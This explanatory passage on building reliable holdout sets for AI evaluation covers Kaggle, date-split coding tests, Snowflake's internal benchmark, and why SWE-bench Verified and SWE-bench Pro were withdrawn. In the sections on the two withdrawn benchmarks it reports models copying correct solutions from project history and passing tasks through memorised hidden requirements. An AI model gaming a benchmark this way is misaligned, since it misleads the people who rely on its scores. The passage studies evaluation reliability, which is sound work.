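Kaggle's public and private sets serve as the search set and the selection set. Each private set decides only one competition, so no later contestant can tune against its results there. However, there is no audit of the winner, whose private score still includes some luck. That doesn't matter much for awarding a prize, but a company that deploys the winning model should expect it to do somewhat worse than its private score.

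Yearly contests such as the AIME provide fresh items, though only 30 at a time. Another approach is to split a growing collection by date. For a programming task, Ding and colleagues let the search use problems dated up to 30 March and kept the later ones for the final evaluation. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in at least one of several attempts.

| Model | Problems up to 30 March | Later problems |
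|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 40.6% | 24.3% |
| Trained on a random selection of data | 39.9% | 25.9% |
| Trained on data chosen by the better agent strategy | 48.1% | 32.2% |

The later problems were much harder even for the starting model, which no search had influenced, so adaptive overfitting can't explain the 16-point drop. The agents' gain over the starting model was about the same on both groups (7.5 and 7.9 points), while their gain over random data selection fell from 8.2 points to 6.4. Most of the improvement carried over to the later problems, which would not have been clear from the scores alone.

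A company can also renew a benchmark from its own work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks that Snowflake built from code changes its engineers had already reviewed and merged. Scripts run every stage except writing the task descriptions, so Snowflake can add tasks as its code changes. Snowflake also uses the benchmark to develop its own coding agent, so the tasks are a search set for that agent. Each task is worth 1.5 points, and the best agent solved 62 of the 65 in at least one of three attempts, so the current set can't show much further progress.

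### Two withdrawn coding benchmarks

Replacing the items does not help if the method for making them is faulty. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests used to check its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

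OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the task. This amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the sound tasks and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

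The other reason was leakage. The projects are public, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the task did not state, and linked it to a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had improved over the previous six months.

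OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and five engineers who checked the same suspicious cases found 249. Most of the faults again made tests too strict, but some tests were too weak and passed incomplete fixes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the correct solution from the project's history.

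No statistical correction could have repaired SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro. An error budget limits how often a candidate passes by chance, but a model that has memorized the answer passes every time. A larger set of tasks made in the same way would have had the same share of faults. SWE-bench Pro was in effect fresh data for SWE-bench Verified, but it had similar problems because its tasks also came from the history of software projects. Snowflake's tasks also use tests written for particular code changes, so they could have the same faults despite automatic checks and review. Their private source does make leakage less likely.

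The damage from faulty items depends on the candidates. If a faulty test fails both the candidate and the incumbent, it does not affect a paired comparison. If only the candidate passes, because its base model has memorised the answer, the fault counts as an improvement. An operator whose candidates build on public language models should therefore prefer private items created after those models were trained. OpenAI advises anyone who publishes test items to protect them with a password and to include marker text that lets developers filter them out of training data.

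Retiring a benchmark can also favour the organisation that retires it. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better, which gave OpenAI a possible strategic reason to abandon it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the results of leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset. Outsiders could use this record to judge a decision to withdraw a benchmark.

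When an operator cleans a holdout set, the choice of items to check can bias the result. OpenAI's February audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed. Removing the faulty tasks from that group raises scores and leaves in place any task whose tests are too easy to pass. The operator should also check a random sample of the whole set, including items that every candidate gets right. If 16 percent of a holdout set were faulty, a random sample of 200 items would contain about 32 faulty ones, enough to show that the recipe for collecting items needs fixing before anyone uses it again.
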